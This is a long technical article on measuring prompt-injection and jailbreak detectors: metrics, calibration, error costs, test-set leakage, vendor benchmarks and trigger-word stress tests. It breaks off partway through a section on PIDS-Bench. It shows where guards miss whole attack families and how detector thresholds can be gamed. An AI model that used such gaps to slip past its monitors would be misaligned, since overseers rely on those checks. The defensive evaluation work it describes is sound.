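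AUROC identifies the best detector here but is a poor guide to ranking the others. PromptGuard has a clearly higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at 1% FPR. Among the PromptShield versions, the one with the lowest AUROC in the table has the second-highest recall at 1% FPR. At 0.1% FPR, PromptGuard catches more attacks than InjecGuard, reversing their order at 1%, so recall at one FPR cannot substitute for recall at another.

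The comparison favours PromptShield because Jacob and colleagues trained it on one part of their benchmark and tested all the detectors on the other. The two parts used different datasets but similar kinds of attack. This is a reason to discount PromptShield's lead, but it doesn't make AUROC a better guide to the other detectors.

### OpenAI's published tables

OpenAI publishes accuracy tables for a guard that uses a language model, chosen by the developer, to check whether an agent's tool calls and their results fit what the user asked for. The first version of *Prompt Injection Detection* reported a test on 500 misaligned and 500 harmless traces of agent conversations. With gpt-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the table, the guard had an AUROC of 0.943 and a recall of 0.000 at a 1% false positive rate.

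The other columns help explain the zero. At 80% recall, the guard's precision was 0.982. On a balanced test set, FPR = recall × (1 / precision − 1), so its FPR at that recall was about 1.5%, or seven or eight of the 500 harmless traces. The guard went from catching nothing at 1% FPR to catching four fifths of the attacks at about 1.5%. The likely cause is that several harmless traces share the top score with most of the attacks, so no threshold can separate them and the developer has to flag the whole group or none of it.

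So the zero is less damning than it looks, because it depended on only two or three harmless traces. The rest of the row is more damning. At 95% recall the precision was 0.695, which implies an FPR of about 42%. Even the operating point that looks good, with a precision of 0.982 and an FPR of 1.5%, would give the retailer nearly 15,000 false alarms a day, and its precision would fall to about 5%.

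The later version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* has a new table, in which the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, has an AUROC of 0.9865, a precision of 0.9986 at 95% recall and, again, a recall of 0.0000 at 1% FPR. The test included 1,486 attacks and only 97 harmless traces. One false alarm in 97 is more than 1%, so recall at 1% FPR could be above zero only at a threshold that produced no false alarms. The precision figure is just as misleading, because attacks made up 94% of the test and a guard that flagged everything would have had a precision of 0.94. A precision of 0.9986 corresponds to about two false alarms, or 2% of the harmless traces. At that rate, the retailer's guard would flag about 20,000 harmless requests a day.

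The table in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* comes from a larger test, with 4,000 conversations split evenly between jailbreaks and harmless chats. The default gpt-4.1-mini again has a respectable AUROC, 0.928, but a recall of 0.000 at 1% FPR. Its precision at 95% recall is 0.500, which a guard could get on a balanced test by flagging every conversation. The larger gpt-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.999 and caught all the jailbreaks at 1% FPR, but took about twice as long. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting more than AUROC, which alone would have made the default look only slightly weaker than the larger model.

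### Recall for each family of attack

The pockets of failure that NIST's Playbook warns about can cover a whole type of attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used twelve families of published jailbreaks, each a set of attacks built by the same method, and included an improbability filter for comparison.

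The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag a chosen share of one collection of harmless prompts, then measured its FPR on other harmless prompts. Thresholds set on 200 curated instructions with a target of 5% did not hold on prompts from real users. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic, depending on the model. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could explain an FPR of up to about 9%. When the researchers instead set the thresholds on about 1,000 prompts from real users, the FPR returned to nearly 5%, but MTK's average recall also fell, because part of its earlier recall had come from flagging far more harmless prompts than the target allowed.

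With the corrected thresholds, MTK on Llama 3 had an average recall of 74% over the twelve families. For one family, which the paper abbreviates as SAA, its AUROC was 0.918 but its recall was 0.2%. On Llama 2, SAA had an AUROC of 0.942 and a recall of 11.4%, but recall jumped to 100% when the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Nearly all the SAA attacks had scores just below the threshold. The AUROC was high because the detector ranked these attacks above most harmless prompts, but a retailer with a 5% limit on false positives would have let almost nine in ten through on Llama 2.

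In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20% at the 5% budget. At the stricter 1% budget, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% recall over the twelve families, and the detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, averaged only 17.4%. A buyer who chose by AUROC would have rejected the improbability filter, the only detector that reliably stopped SAA attacks. Its average AUROC was below 0.6 on every model, but it caught every SAA attack at the 1% budget on three of the four models.

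Developers may not be able to close such a gap without opening another. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. On Llama 3, adding examples resembling SAA to the bank raised recall on SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average recall on the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA too, and reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

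Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a strict FPR, 1% where possible, along with the FPR measured on realistic traffic. They would keep AUROC as a supplementary measure of ranking. Their attackers reused published jailbreaks and did not adapt to the detectors, so the recall figures are probably optimistic. The models are also fairly old. Neither limitation weakens the recommendation, because it is based on how the metrics behave.

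### What a calibrated score means

A guard's score of 0.9 for an email can be read as a 90% chance that the email is an attack only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of all inputs with scores near 0.9 are attacks. Some researchers, including Tehabsim and colleagues, also use "calibration" for the separate task of setting the threshold.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the guard's decisions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct decisions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a small guard that screens a model's answers. Adjusting the scores with a single fitted number reduced the ECE to 1.5%.

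A guard's calibration can change without changing how it ranks inputs. If a developer halved every score, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but a given score would correspond to a different probability of attack. A guard can also have a low average error while erring in opposite directions on attacks and harmless inputs, as *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of LLM moderators, found for some models.

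Adjusting a threshold also works only if the scores take many different values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares the small guard with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning guard scored 99.8% of inputs at zero or one, and at 1% FPR it kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) similarly found that reasoning can make a detector more accurate overall and still reduce its recall at a strict FPR. OpenAI's jailbreak documentation advises starting at a threshold of 0.7 and raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if there are too many false positives, but this does not remove false positives that score 1.0.

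Even a perfectly calibrated guard is calibrated only for the base rate in its calibration data. Suppose the developer used data that was half attacks. To adjust a score for live use, the retailer converts it to odds, score / (1 − score), and multiplies them by its own ratio of attacks to harmless requests, 1 to 999. A score of 0.5 then means a 0.1% chance of an attack, which is the retailer's base rate. A score of 0.99 means about 9%.

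### What each error costs

Google's teaching page *ROC and AUC* recommends choosing a threshold with a lower FPR, even if recall falls, when false alarms are worse than misses, and one with higher recall, even if the FPR rises, when misses are worse. The retailer can turn this rule into a calculation. The table applies PromptShield's best results to a day of the retailer's traffic, assuming they carry over.

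| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Additional false alarms per additional attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 475 | 500 | 49% | – |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% | 18 |
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% | 71 |

Suppose a missed attack costs £100 on average and a false alarm costs £2 in staff time and lost goodwill. Catching one more attack is then worth up to 50 additional false alarms, so the retailer should choose an FPR of 0.5%. At that rate, errors would cost £22,190 a day, compared with £25,180 at 1%. If a false alarm cost £10, an FPR of 0.1% would be the cheapest of the four. The £100 has to be an average over all missed attacks, including those the main model refuses anyway. It is harder to estimate than the cost of a false alarm, since one leaked customer database could cost more than a year of fraudulent refunds.

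With calibrated scores, the retailer can calculate the threshold directly. It should flag a request when the chance of an attack exceeds C / (C + M), where C is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. At £2 and £100 that is about 2%, so the costs justify stopping a message that is 98% likely to be harmless. For the guard calibrated on balanced data, a 2% chance corresponds to a score of about 0.95. The common default of 0.5 would be right for that guard only if a miss cost about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

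*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's engineers set a threshold by weighting errors. Their detectors read the activations of Gemini, Google's language model, to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The engineers gave a weight of 50 to the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate and 2 to the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, they combine how serious an error is with how often it can occur. If the retailer used the 50 and the 5 at its own base rate, it would in effect treat one missed attack as equal to about 100 false alarms.

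All this assumes that a flag stops the request. If a flag instead sends the request to a slower and better check, low precision matters much less. The Gemini engineers tested such a cascade, in which a lightweight detector handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. In the retailer's case, the first guard would pass on 10,940 requests, about 1% of the traffic, and 9% of those would be attacks. A second check that caught 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless requests would leave 855 true alarms and 200 false ones, a precision of 81%. The 2% is doubtful, because the harmless requests that reach the second check resembled attacks closely enough for the first guard to flag them. An FPR measured on ordinary traffic would therefore be too optimistic.

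### How many examples a test needs

A test gives an estimate of a guard's true FPR. If the measured rate is p on n harmless inputs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). To estimate an FPR near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the retailer would need about 9,500 harmless messages. The formula works badly when there are only a few false positives, and it fails when there are none because it gives an interval of zero width.

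If a test of n harmless inputs produces no false alarms, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the FPR at about 3 / n. For example, if the true FPR were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 independent inputs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A clean result on 3,000 inputs therefore supports an FPR below about 0.1%. Even with no false alarms, the 97 harmless traces in OpenAI's newer test could only have supported an FPR below about 3%.

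Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they reported an upper limit of 0.4% on the FPR along with the observed zero. They were right to report the limit, because the classifier's recall was 76%, and at the retailer's base rate an FPR of 0.4% would reduce its precision to about 16%, compared with the 100% implied by an FPR of zero.

Breaking results down by attack family makes the samples smaller still. One family in the *Beyond AUROC* test had 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama 2, a recall of 74% with a confidence interval of about 51% to 88%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports recall of 96% for one source of attacks and 50% for another, but warns that all of these groups, with 6 to 50 records each, were too small to support an estimate. An organisation that wants reliable figures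 for twelve families needs several hundred attacks in each.

These formulas also assume that the inputs are independent draws from the traffic in question. Fifty copies of one email with different names in the greeting provide little more information than one copy, and one attacker's repeated attempts are not independent either.

Recall at a fixed FPR has a sampling problem because a few extreme scores determine the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses one test set with 585 harmless tool outputs. An FPR of 1% allows five false alarms, so the sixth-highest harmless score sets the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold on the same harmless inputs they then evaluated, which they note favours the detectors because a real deployment has to choose in advance. Jacob and colleagues did the same for PromptShield and wrote that in retrospect they should have used separate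 validation data.

### The numbers a reader needs

F1 cannot replace the two error rates. The guard in the small test described earlier had a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, which gave it an F1 of 0.92. A guard with a recall of 86% and an FPR of 0.3% has the same F1 on a balanced test. The first guard would raise 49,950 false alarms a day for the retailer, and the second would raise 2,997.

Precision and recall are enough if readers also know the share of attacks in the test, because they can then calculate the FPR. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* lets developers compute precision, recall, F1 and AUROC on their own labelled data, so developers who use it should also publish the make-up of that data. Mozilla.ai maintains a collection of guards, and its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold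 policy and testing software.

Before a reader can work out what a guard would do on their own traffic, a report has to give:

- the threshold, and the data on which the testers chose it
- the number of attacks in the test and the number the guard flagged, for each family
- the number of harmless inputs and the number the guard flagged, with lookalikes separate from ordinary traffic
- what counts as one input: a message, a window of text, a document or a whole session

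The reader has to supply the base rate. If they don't know it, they can repeat the calculation for one attack in 100, in 1,000 and in 10,000 to see whether the guard would still be worth running at each rate.

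## Scores on labelled test sets

Published recall and false positive rates come from test sets, which are collections of inputs labelled as attacks or harmless. Whoever builds a test set chooses where the inputs come from, how to label them, which of them the guard may train on and often the threshold. These choices can affect the scores more than the guard itself does. Two companies tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, each on its own collection of attacks, and one reported a recall of 6% and the other 46%.

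### How a test set is made

The attacks come from public hacking games, jailbreaks that users shared online, and researchers who wrote them or generated them with a language model. To test for indirect injection, researchers usually plant an instruction in an ordinary document such as an email. The harmless inputs mostly come from other sources, such as questions written to train chatbots or the Enron email archive. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 inputs in total. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text.

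A builder can label a dataset from a single source in one step, for instance by counting everything typed into a hacking game as an attack. When sources are mixed, each input has to be labelled separately. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) had experts label 145 newly written prompts. Their agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *CircleGuardBench*, a test for moderation models, used three language models to judge each response and dropped the responses on which they disagreed. This gives cleaner labels, but it probably also makes the test easier by removing borderline cases that guards get wrong.

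Developers then train the guard on one part of the data, choose the threshold on another (the validation data) and test on the rest. If they have little data, they may use cross-validation, for example dividing it into five parts and training five times, each time testing on the part they left out. With either method, a random split puts emails from the same archive, or attempts from the same game, in both the training and test data.

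To measure how much this raises scores, Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and then tested on it. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. On three other models, leaving datasets out lowered AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The most worrying result for a company with a support inbox is that the detector wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron emails when it had not trained on others from the archive, compared with 0.8% when it had.

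The detectors had probably learned what each dataset looks like. Another classifier, using the same activations, identified an input's dataset 89% of the time. If every Enron email in the data is harmless, a detector can label those emails correctly just by recognising the archive. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. Commercial guards, which Fomin did not retrain in this way, may lose more or less accuracy. But a retailer's messages are normally a left-out dataset, because the supplier has never seen them.

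The last choice is the threshold, which developers should fix on validation data before they run the test. Many users never choose one. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) noticed users of decision models, a new type of fast and cheap classifier, keeping the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task.

### The public sets

Most published scores for injection and jailbreak detectors come from a small number of public test sets. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) used 16 of them, 14 of which date from 2023 or 2024. The table describes some of the best-known sets.

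| Set | Year | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 2023 | 662 short prompts, some of them direct injections and the rest harmless |
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | Entries to a worldwide competition in attacking language models |
| Gandalf | 2023 | Players' attempts to make a model reveal a password; attacks only |
| jackhhao | 2023 | Jailbreaks, many using role-play, and harmless prompts |
| BIPIA | 2023 | Indirect injections planted in emails, tables, news articles and other documents |
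| safe-guard | 2024 | About 10,300 synthetic prompts, roughly 30% of them attacks |
| NotInject | 2024 | 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks |
| LLMail-Inject | 2025 | Attack emails from a contest whose entrants could adapt to the defences; attacks only |
| ILION-Bench | 2026 | About 400 prompts for testing safety checks on agents, built around role-play |

The sets from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Their attacks target models that companies have since replaced, and guard developers have had years to train on them. Many of the attacks also have unrealistic goals. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a review by HiddenLayer, which has its own injection detector, reports that public attacks typically have very narrow objectives, such as making a model print a fixed taunt, whereas someone attacking the retailer's assistant wants a refund or an order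 history.

HiddenLayer recommends a set from the company Qualifire for testing chatbots. It has 5,000 mostly English prompts, 40% of them jailbreaks. Scores on this set also depend on how the data is split. Fomin's detector was 95.8% accurate after training on other Qualifire prompts and 77.8% accurate without them. Lakera, which sells a guard, maintains a benchmark called PINT that includes chats, public documents and injections inside much longer texts. The company promises not to train its guard on any PINT input, even if a customer submits the same text, but outsiders can't verify this.

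### Test data in the training set

A guard may classify a test prompt correctly only because that prompt was in its training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper introducing a small guard, is unusual in reporting this overlap. After training the guard, its developers compared their test sets with 736,803 texts from the training data. They found matches for 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a set about harmful content, and for 27.1% of a Russian injection set. The English version of the Russian set contains the same items in translation, but its measured overlap was only 0.07% because the scan could not detect translated copies. A low overlap figure therefore does not rule out that a guard trained on translations of the test items.

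Overlap on this scale has a limited effect if it only helps with the copied items. If a guard catches 95% of the attacks in a test, including all of the 27% it trained on, it catches about 93% of the others. Its miss rate on new attacks is therefore about 7% rather than 5%. Training on the same source can have a much larger effect, as Fomin's results suggest, because it also helps with items the guard has never seen.

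Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* collection has records for *Deepset*, *Jasper*, *PIGuard* and *Prompt Guard 2* that include the same three test sets, with each guard run at its default setting. The collection attaches a warning to a score when the guard's training data overlapped with the test, and an asterisk in the table marks these warnings.

| Guard | F1 on deepset | FPR on NotInject | Recall on Gandalf |
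|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 0.99* | 71% | 88% |
| Jasper | 0.98* | 84% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 0.80 | 8%* | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.24 | 3% | 97% |

The guards' ranking on the deepset set is the exact reverse of their ranking on Gandalf, where none of them has a warning. The two guards with almost perfect scores in the first column flag most of NotInject's harmless prompts, so a retailer that chose a guard by that column would block a large share of its customers. PIGuard's low FPR also needs caution, because it was measured on the set where PIGuard has a warning.

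These records don't prove that overlap caused the high scores. A guard that caught 8 of 60 attacks with no false alarms would get Prompt Guard 2's F1 of 0.24, so the problem is missed attacks. Meta designed this version to look for explicit attacks, and it may pass milder prompts that the deepset set labels as injections. The warning is also only a yes or no, so it doesn't show how much of the test a guard had trained on.

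Testing guard models on newly written attacks avoids the problem of test inputs appearing in their training data. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 inputs from public sets and on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public inputs to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the guards' training data included the public data.

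The two groups also differed in other ways. Harmless inputs made up about 500 of the 1,300 public inputs but only 10 of the new ones, and many of the new attacks were disguised as business or research requests, which may be harder for any guard to catch. The difference in the share of harmless inputs cannot explain the whole drop, because even if Qwen3Guard correctly allowed every harmless public input, it must have caught more than 80% of the public attacks, but it caught at most 36% of the new ones. This test cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from harder attacks.

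### Thresholds and harmless inputs

Goehausen and Sousa's results show how much tuning the threshold separately for each test set can raise a detector's scores. With one threshold for all 16 sets, their detector had an F1 of 80.2% on BIPIA. With a threshold chosen for BIPIA alone, it reached 91.9% with no false alarms. On ILION-Bench, a separate threshold raised F1 from 74.6% to 83.6%, at an FPR of 7.9%. The retailer can't tune thresholds this way, because its live messages don't come from a known test set.

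Other publishers give no operating point. When Goehausen and Sousa collected competitors' results, they found the FPR less often than any other metric. Recall means little without the FPR. A Deepset detector in Fomin's tests caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. Fomin also gave one judge model four differently worded sets of instructions. Its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11%, with an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, with an FPR of 18.9%, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either recall figure.

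Even the 18.9% depends on which harmless inputs the tester used. With the instructions that gave 93% recall, the judge flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. The judge would be almost useless for a support inbox, but a test without harmless emails would not reveal this.

Mozilla.ai ran a test of that kind in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which compared ten open detectors. The attacks were 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables from BIPIA, while the harmless inputs were 11,248 prompts from WildGuardMix, a content moderation dataset. A guard that flagged anything resembling an email would have caught every email attack without raising false alarms.

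Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard did best, with an F1 of 0.86 on emails and 0.91 on tables. But judging by the published precision and recall, PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. It caught a slightly smaller share of the attacks in tables, but its F1 was higher there because the table test had twice as many attacks for the same harmless prompts. Another guard, Sentinel, had the highest F1 on emails, 0.87, but scored only 0.03 on tables because its recall fell from 82% to 2%. The retailer would want to know whether its orders arrive as emails or tables.

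Harmless inputs can also be too easy to classify, as general-knowledge questions usually are. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared guards on several platforms and found that they commonly flagged harmless code-review requests. A company whose users are programmers would need such requests in its test set.

### Attacks mixed with harmful content

Some tests count any request for harmful content as an attack, whether or not the user tries to manipulate the model. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2, which has a different purpose, caught 36.7%, 48.5% and 37.3% respectively.

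The mix of attacks in a test then determines which guard scores higher. If half were plainly harmful requests and half were jailbreaks, Llama Guard would score 63% and Prompt Guard 2 would score 43%. If only one in ten were a plainly harmful request and the rest were jailbreaks, Prompt Guard 2 would score 47% and Llama Guard 36%. The retailer worries mostly about injection, so it needs a separate score for those attacks.

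Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that these models have no common evaluation standard. It uses three open datasets that mainly concern harmful content, so its rankings are little help in choosing an injection detector.

### Vendors' leaderboards

GuardionAI sells a guard called ModernGuard and publishes *Agent Security Benchmark*, which it advertises as using identical attack conditions for all vendors. ModernGuard ranks first on the company's prompt injection leaderboard. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) describes a test by another vendor, Alice, that used more than 28,000 prompts and ranked Alice's own guard first. The two companies tested some of the same competitors.

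| Guard | Recall (GuardionAI) | FPR (GuardionAI) | Recall (Alice) | FPR (Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 85% | 16.3% | – | – |
| Alice | – | – | 83% | 5.4% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 28% | 2.4% | 27% | 2.8% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 6% | 0.3% | 46% | 9.8% |
| Google Model Armor | 11% | 4.7% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 | – | – | 51% | 7.0% |
| ProtectAI | – | – | 72% | 27.5% |
| Deepset | – | – | 96% | 77.0% |

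These figures are vendors' claims about their competitors, and the choice of metric favours the publisher. ModernGuard has the highest FPR of the four guards GuardionAI tested. At that rate it would flag about 163,000 of the retailer's harmless requests a day, compared with about 3,000 for Bedrock. GuardionAI ranks by F1, and its published rates imply that almost 60% of its test inputs were attacks, so false alarms barely lower the score. If the share of attacks were about 35%, as in Alice's test, ModernGuard's F1 would fall from 0.86 to about 0.79.

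GuardionAI and Alice report similar figures for Azure but very different ones for Bedrock. The FPRs suggest that Bedrock ran at very different operating points in the two tests. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for injection and jailbreaks, while Alice's attacks included prompts meant to produce hate speech or misinformation. Alice also tested 13 languages, and Bedrock's F1 was 0.38 in French and 0.01 in Chinese. Neither recall figure for Bedrock would be safe to use in a purchasing decision.

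Results from people with less at stake support some of Alice's claims. Like Alice, Fomin and Mozilla.ai found that Deepset's detectors flag most harmless inputs in at least some tests. The results for ProtectAI are more mixed. Alice reports a recall of 72% and an FPR of 27.5%, but Fomin measured an FPR of 4.2% and a recall of 8% on indirect injections. In Mozilla.ai's comparison, version 2 of ProtectAI's detector caught 58% of the email attacks and 4% of the table attacks.

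Meta's published results for Prompt Guard 2 look much stronger than those from an independent evaluation. *GuardNet* (2026) quotes AUROC values of 0.995 and 0.998 from Meta's documentation for two sizes of the model on English jailbreaks. Fomin found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.4%. These results can both be accurate because the evaluations used different attacks and AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds rather than at one.

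Fomin and Mozilla.ai also have some stake in the results. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and included a new detector in the comparison. Mozilla.ai distributes software for running the open guards it tests. But they have less reason than GuardionAI or Alice to want a particular commercial product to score poorly.

Vendors' leaderboards also tend to leave out cheap alternatives, and a buyer who sees only commercial products cannot tell whether any of them is worth paying for. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), an IBM comparison of 15 defences, found that simple baselines could compete with many advanced defences on unfamiliar data. It also found that results differed greatly between styles of jailbreak.

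### The Gate AI evaluation

Goehausen and Sousa work for Constellation Network, the vendor of the Gate detector, but their method is more careful than a typical leaderboard's. They ran five-fold cross-validation on 12,111 samples, chose the threshold with the best F1 at an FPR of at most 1%, and applied that single threshold to all 16 public sets. Gate had a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 1.0%.

They also report the threshold that gave the best F1 without a limit on false alarms, where recall was 98.9% and the FPR was 4.2%. If the retailer saw those rates, the second threshold would catch 35 more attacks a day and raise about 32,000 more false alarms. Few vendors publish enough data for that calculation.

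To compare Gate with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa reset its threshold to match each competitor's published FPR. This is much fairer than comparing F1 scores at unknown thresholds. On the deepset set, at an FPR of 0.7%, Gate had an F1 of 88.7% and Lakera Guard had 82.3%.

Even at a matched FPR, Gate may have an advantage from training, because cross-validation let it train on other parts of the same 16 sets and the competitors may not have done so. Goehausen and Sousa also tested Gate with whole datasets left out of training, and its score on ILION-Bench was far below the average, but the headline scores and rankings come from ordinary cross-validation. They took the competitors' scores from other papers and didn't rerun the products, so samples and versions may differ.

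The matched comparisons are also selective. The main table includes a matched comparison with a competitor other than Lakera only if resetting the threshold improved Gate's own score. On the deepset set, the strongest competitor was Sentinel v2, with an F1 of 88.0%, but the matched comparison is with Vigil, at 61.5%. Only two of the seven comparisons with Lakera use a published FPR for Lakera that is separate from the metric being compared. One is the deepset result, and the other is at an FPR of 29.5%, a rate at which almost nobody would run a guard.

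Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose the matched thresholds on the same data they then scored, which slightly inflates Gate's scores. About 73% of the samples were attacks, so a guard that flagged every input would have had an F1 of 84%, compared with the paper's overall F1 of 97.4%. The paper does not cover attackers who adapt to the detector, and the version customers use was trained further on internal data, so its results may differ.

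### What a fixed test is good for

A labelled set can rank guards fairly if every guard runs on the same inputs at the same FPR and none was trained on the data. The ranking applies to that mixture of inputs, and Sentinel's results on emails and tables show that a small change to the mixture may change the ranking.

Checking for regressions is a less demanding use of a labelled test set. Before installing an update, the retailer can run the old and new versions of its guard on the same test set. Errors in the labels affect both versions, so a difference between their scores is still informative. But the new version's score may rise without any improvement if the supplier has since added the test data to its training set. Shire and Kim avoided this by removing copies of their test inputs from the new training examples before retraining.

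Public tools make such checks easier. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) describes how developers can test a guard configuration on their own machine against large public risk datasets. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares decision models with Red Hat's guardrails on performance, cost and latency. A company should check all three before replacing one type of guard with another.

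The retailer should compare the verdict on each input as well as the overall score, because very different sets of verdicts can produce the same score. Mozilla.ai ran a judge called FlowJudge three times on the same set of agents' tool calls, with the same examples in its instructions. FlowJudge's F1 was 0.5 each time, but agreement between runs was only 0.26 or 0.27 on Cohen's kappa.

The retailer cannot learn from any fixed test set what share of next month's attacks its guard will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of those attacks. The false positive rate is easier to estimate, because the retailer has plenty of its own harmless messages to label.

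## Stress tests with unfamiliar inputs

A stress test changes one feature of a guard's input, such as its vocabulary, subject, format or language, and measures how the error rates change. If everything else stays the same, the tester can be fairly confident about what caused any difference. Testers pick features they expect to cause trouble, so an FPR of 30% on a stress set does not mean a guard would flag 30% of the retailer's harmless messages. Most published stress tests also use single messages in English and attackers who do not adapt to the guard.

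### Trigger words

The standard test for over-defence is the NotInject set of harmless prompts. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and harmless prompts to find trigger words, which were much more common in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed unsuitable words from the list. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and people checked the results. The set has equal numbers of prompts with one, two and three trigger words.

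Li and Liu mention "ignore" and "cancel" as words that trigger existing guards, so a shop's guard could block customers who ask to cancel an order. They also tested the guards on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks.

| Guard | FPR on ordinary prompts | FPR on NotInject | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (first version) | 73% | 99% | 97% |
| Deepset | 66% | 95% | 92% |
| Fmops | 65% | 94% | 94% |
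| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 9% | 13% | 79% |
| Lakera Guard | 9% | 12% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 0.3% | 28% |

The first three guards flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so trigger words explain only part of their poor results on NotInject. ProtectAI's results are clearer evidence that trigger words matter, because its FPR tripled and, within NotInject, rose from 24% with one trigger word to 52% with two and 54% with three. The comparison within NotInject isn't perfectly controlled, because technical questions make up 16 of the 113 one-word prompts and 41 of the 113 three-word prompts.

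Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a guard that never flags anything would score 100%, although Li and Liu compare an accuracy of 50% to random guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored nearly 100% on NotInject but caught only 28% of the attacks.

More recent guards do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the FPR of Granite, a guard for harmful content, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none of the 339 prompts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on its FPR for prompts of this kind.

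Li and Liu also tried to fix the problem by retraining their own guard. They fed a first version of it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens and retrained the guard with them. Its FPR on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while recall rose from 76% to 77%. With 2,000 examples, the FPR fell to 7%, but recall dropped to 71%. They first called the guard InjecGuard and renamed it in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *PIGuard*.

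However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training examples and the NotInject prompts from the same instructions, so the guard may partly have learned that model's style. On difficult harmless prompts from Lakera's PINT benchmark, the retraining lowered the FPR only from 12% to 9%.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested for both kinds of error with examples suited to a particular application's context. Existing detectors made many errors of both kinds, and a guard trained on the new data made far fewer. But as Shire and Kim point out, language models wrote the harmless prompts in both NotInject and *CAPTURE*, starting from trigger words. Neither test shows how detectors handle harmless prompts written by real people.

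### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench, published in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026, partly to fill this gap. Its main collection has 35,000 prompts, divided into training, validation and test data. All paraphrases of one original prompt stay in the same part. Shire and Kim froze every file and published its digital fingerprint, so anyone can check that nobody has since changed the test. They measured the detectors under four conditions:

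- **Ordinary inputs:** 3,918 test prompts from the same sources as the training data.
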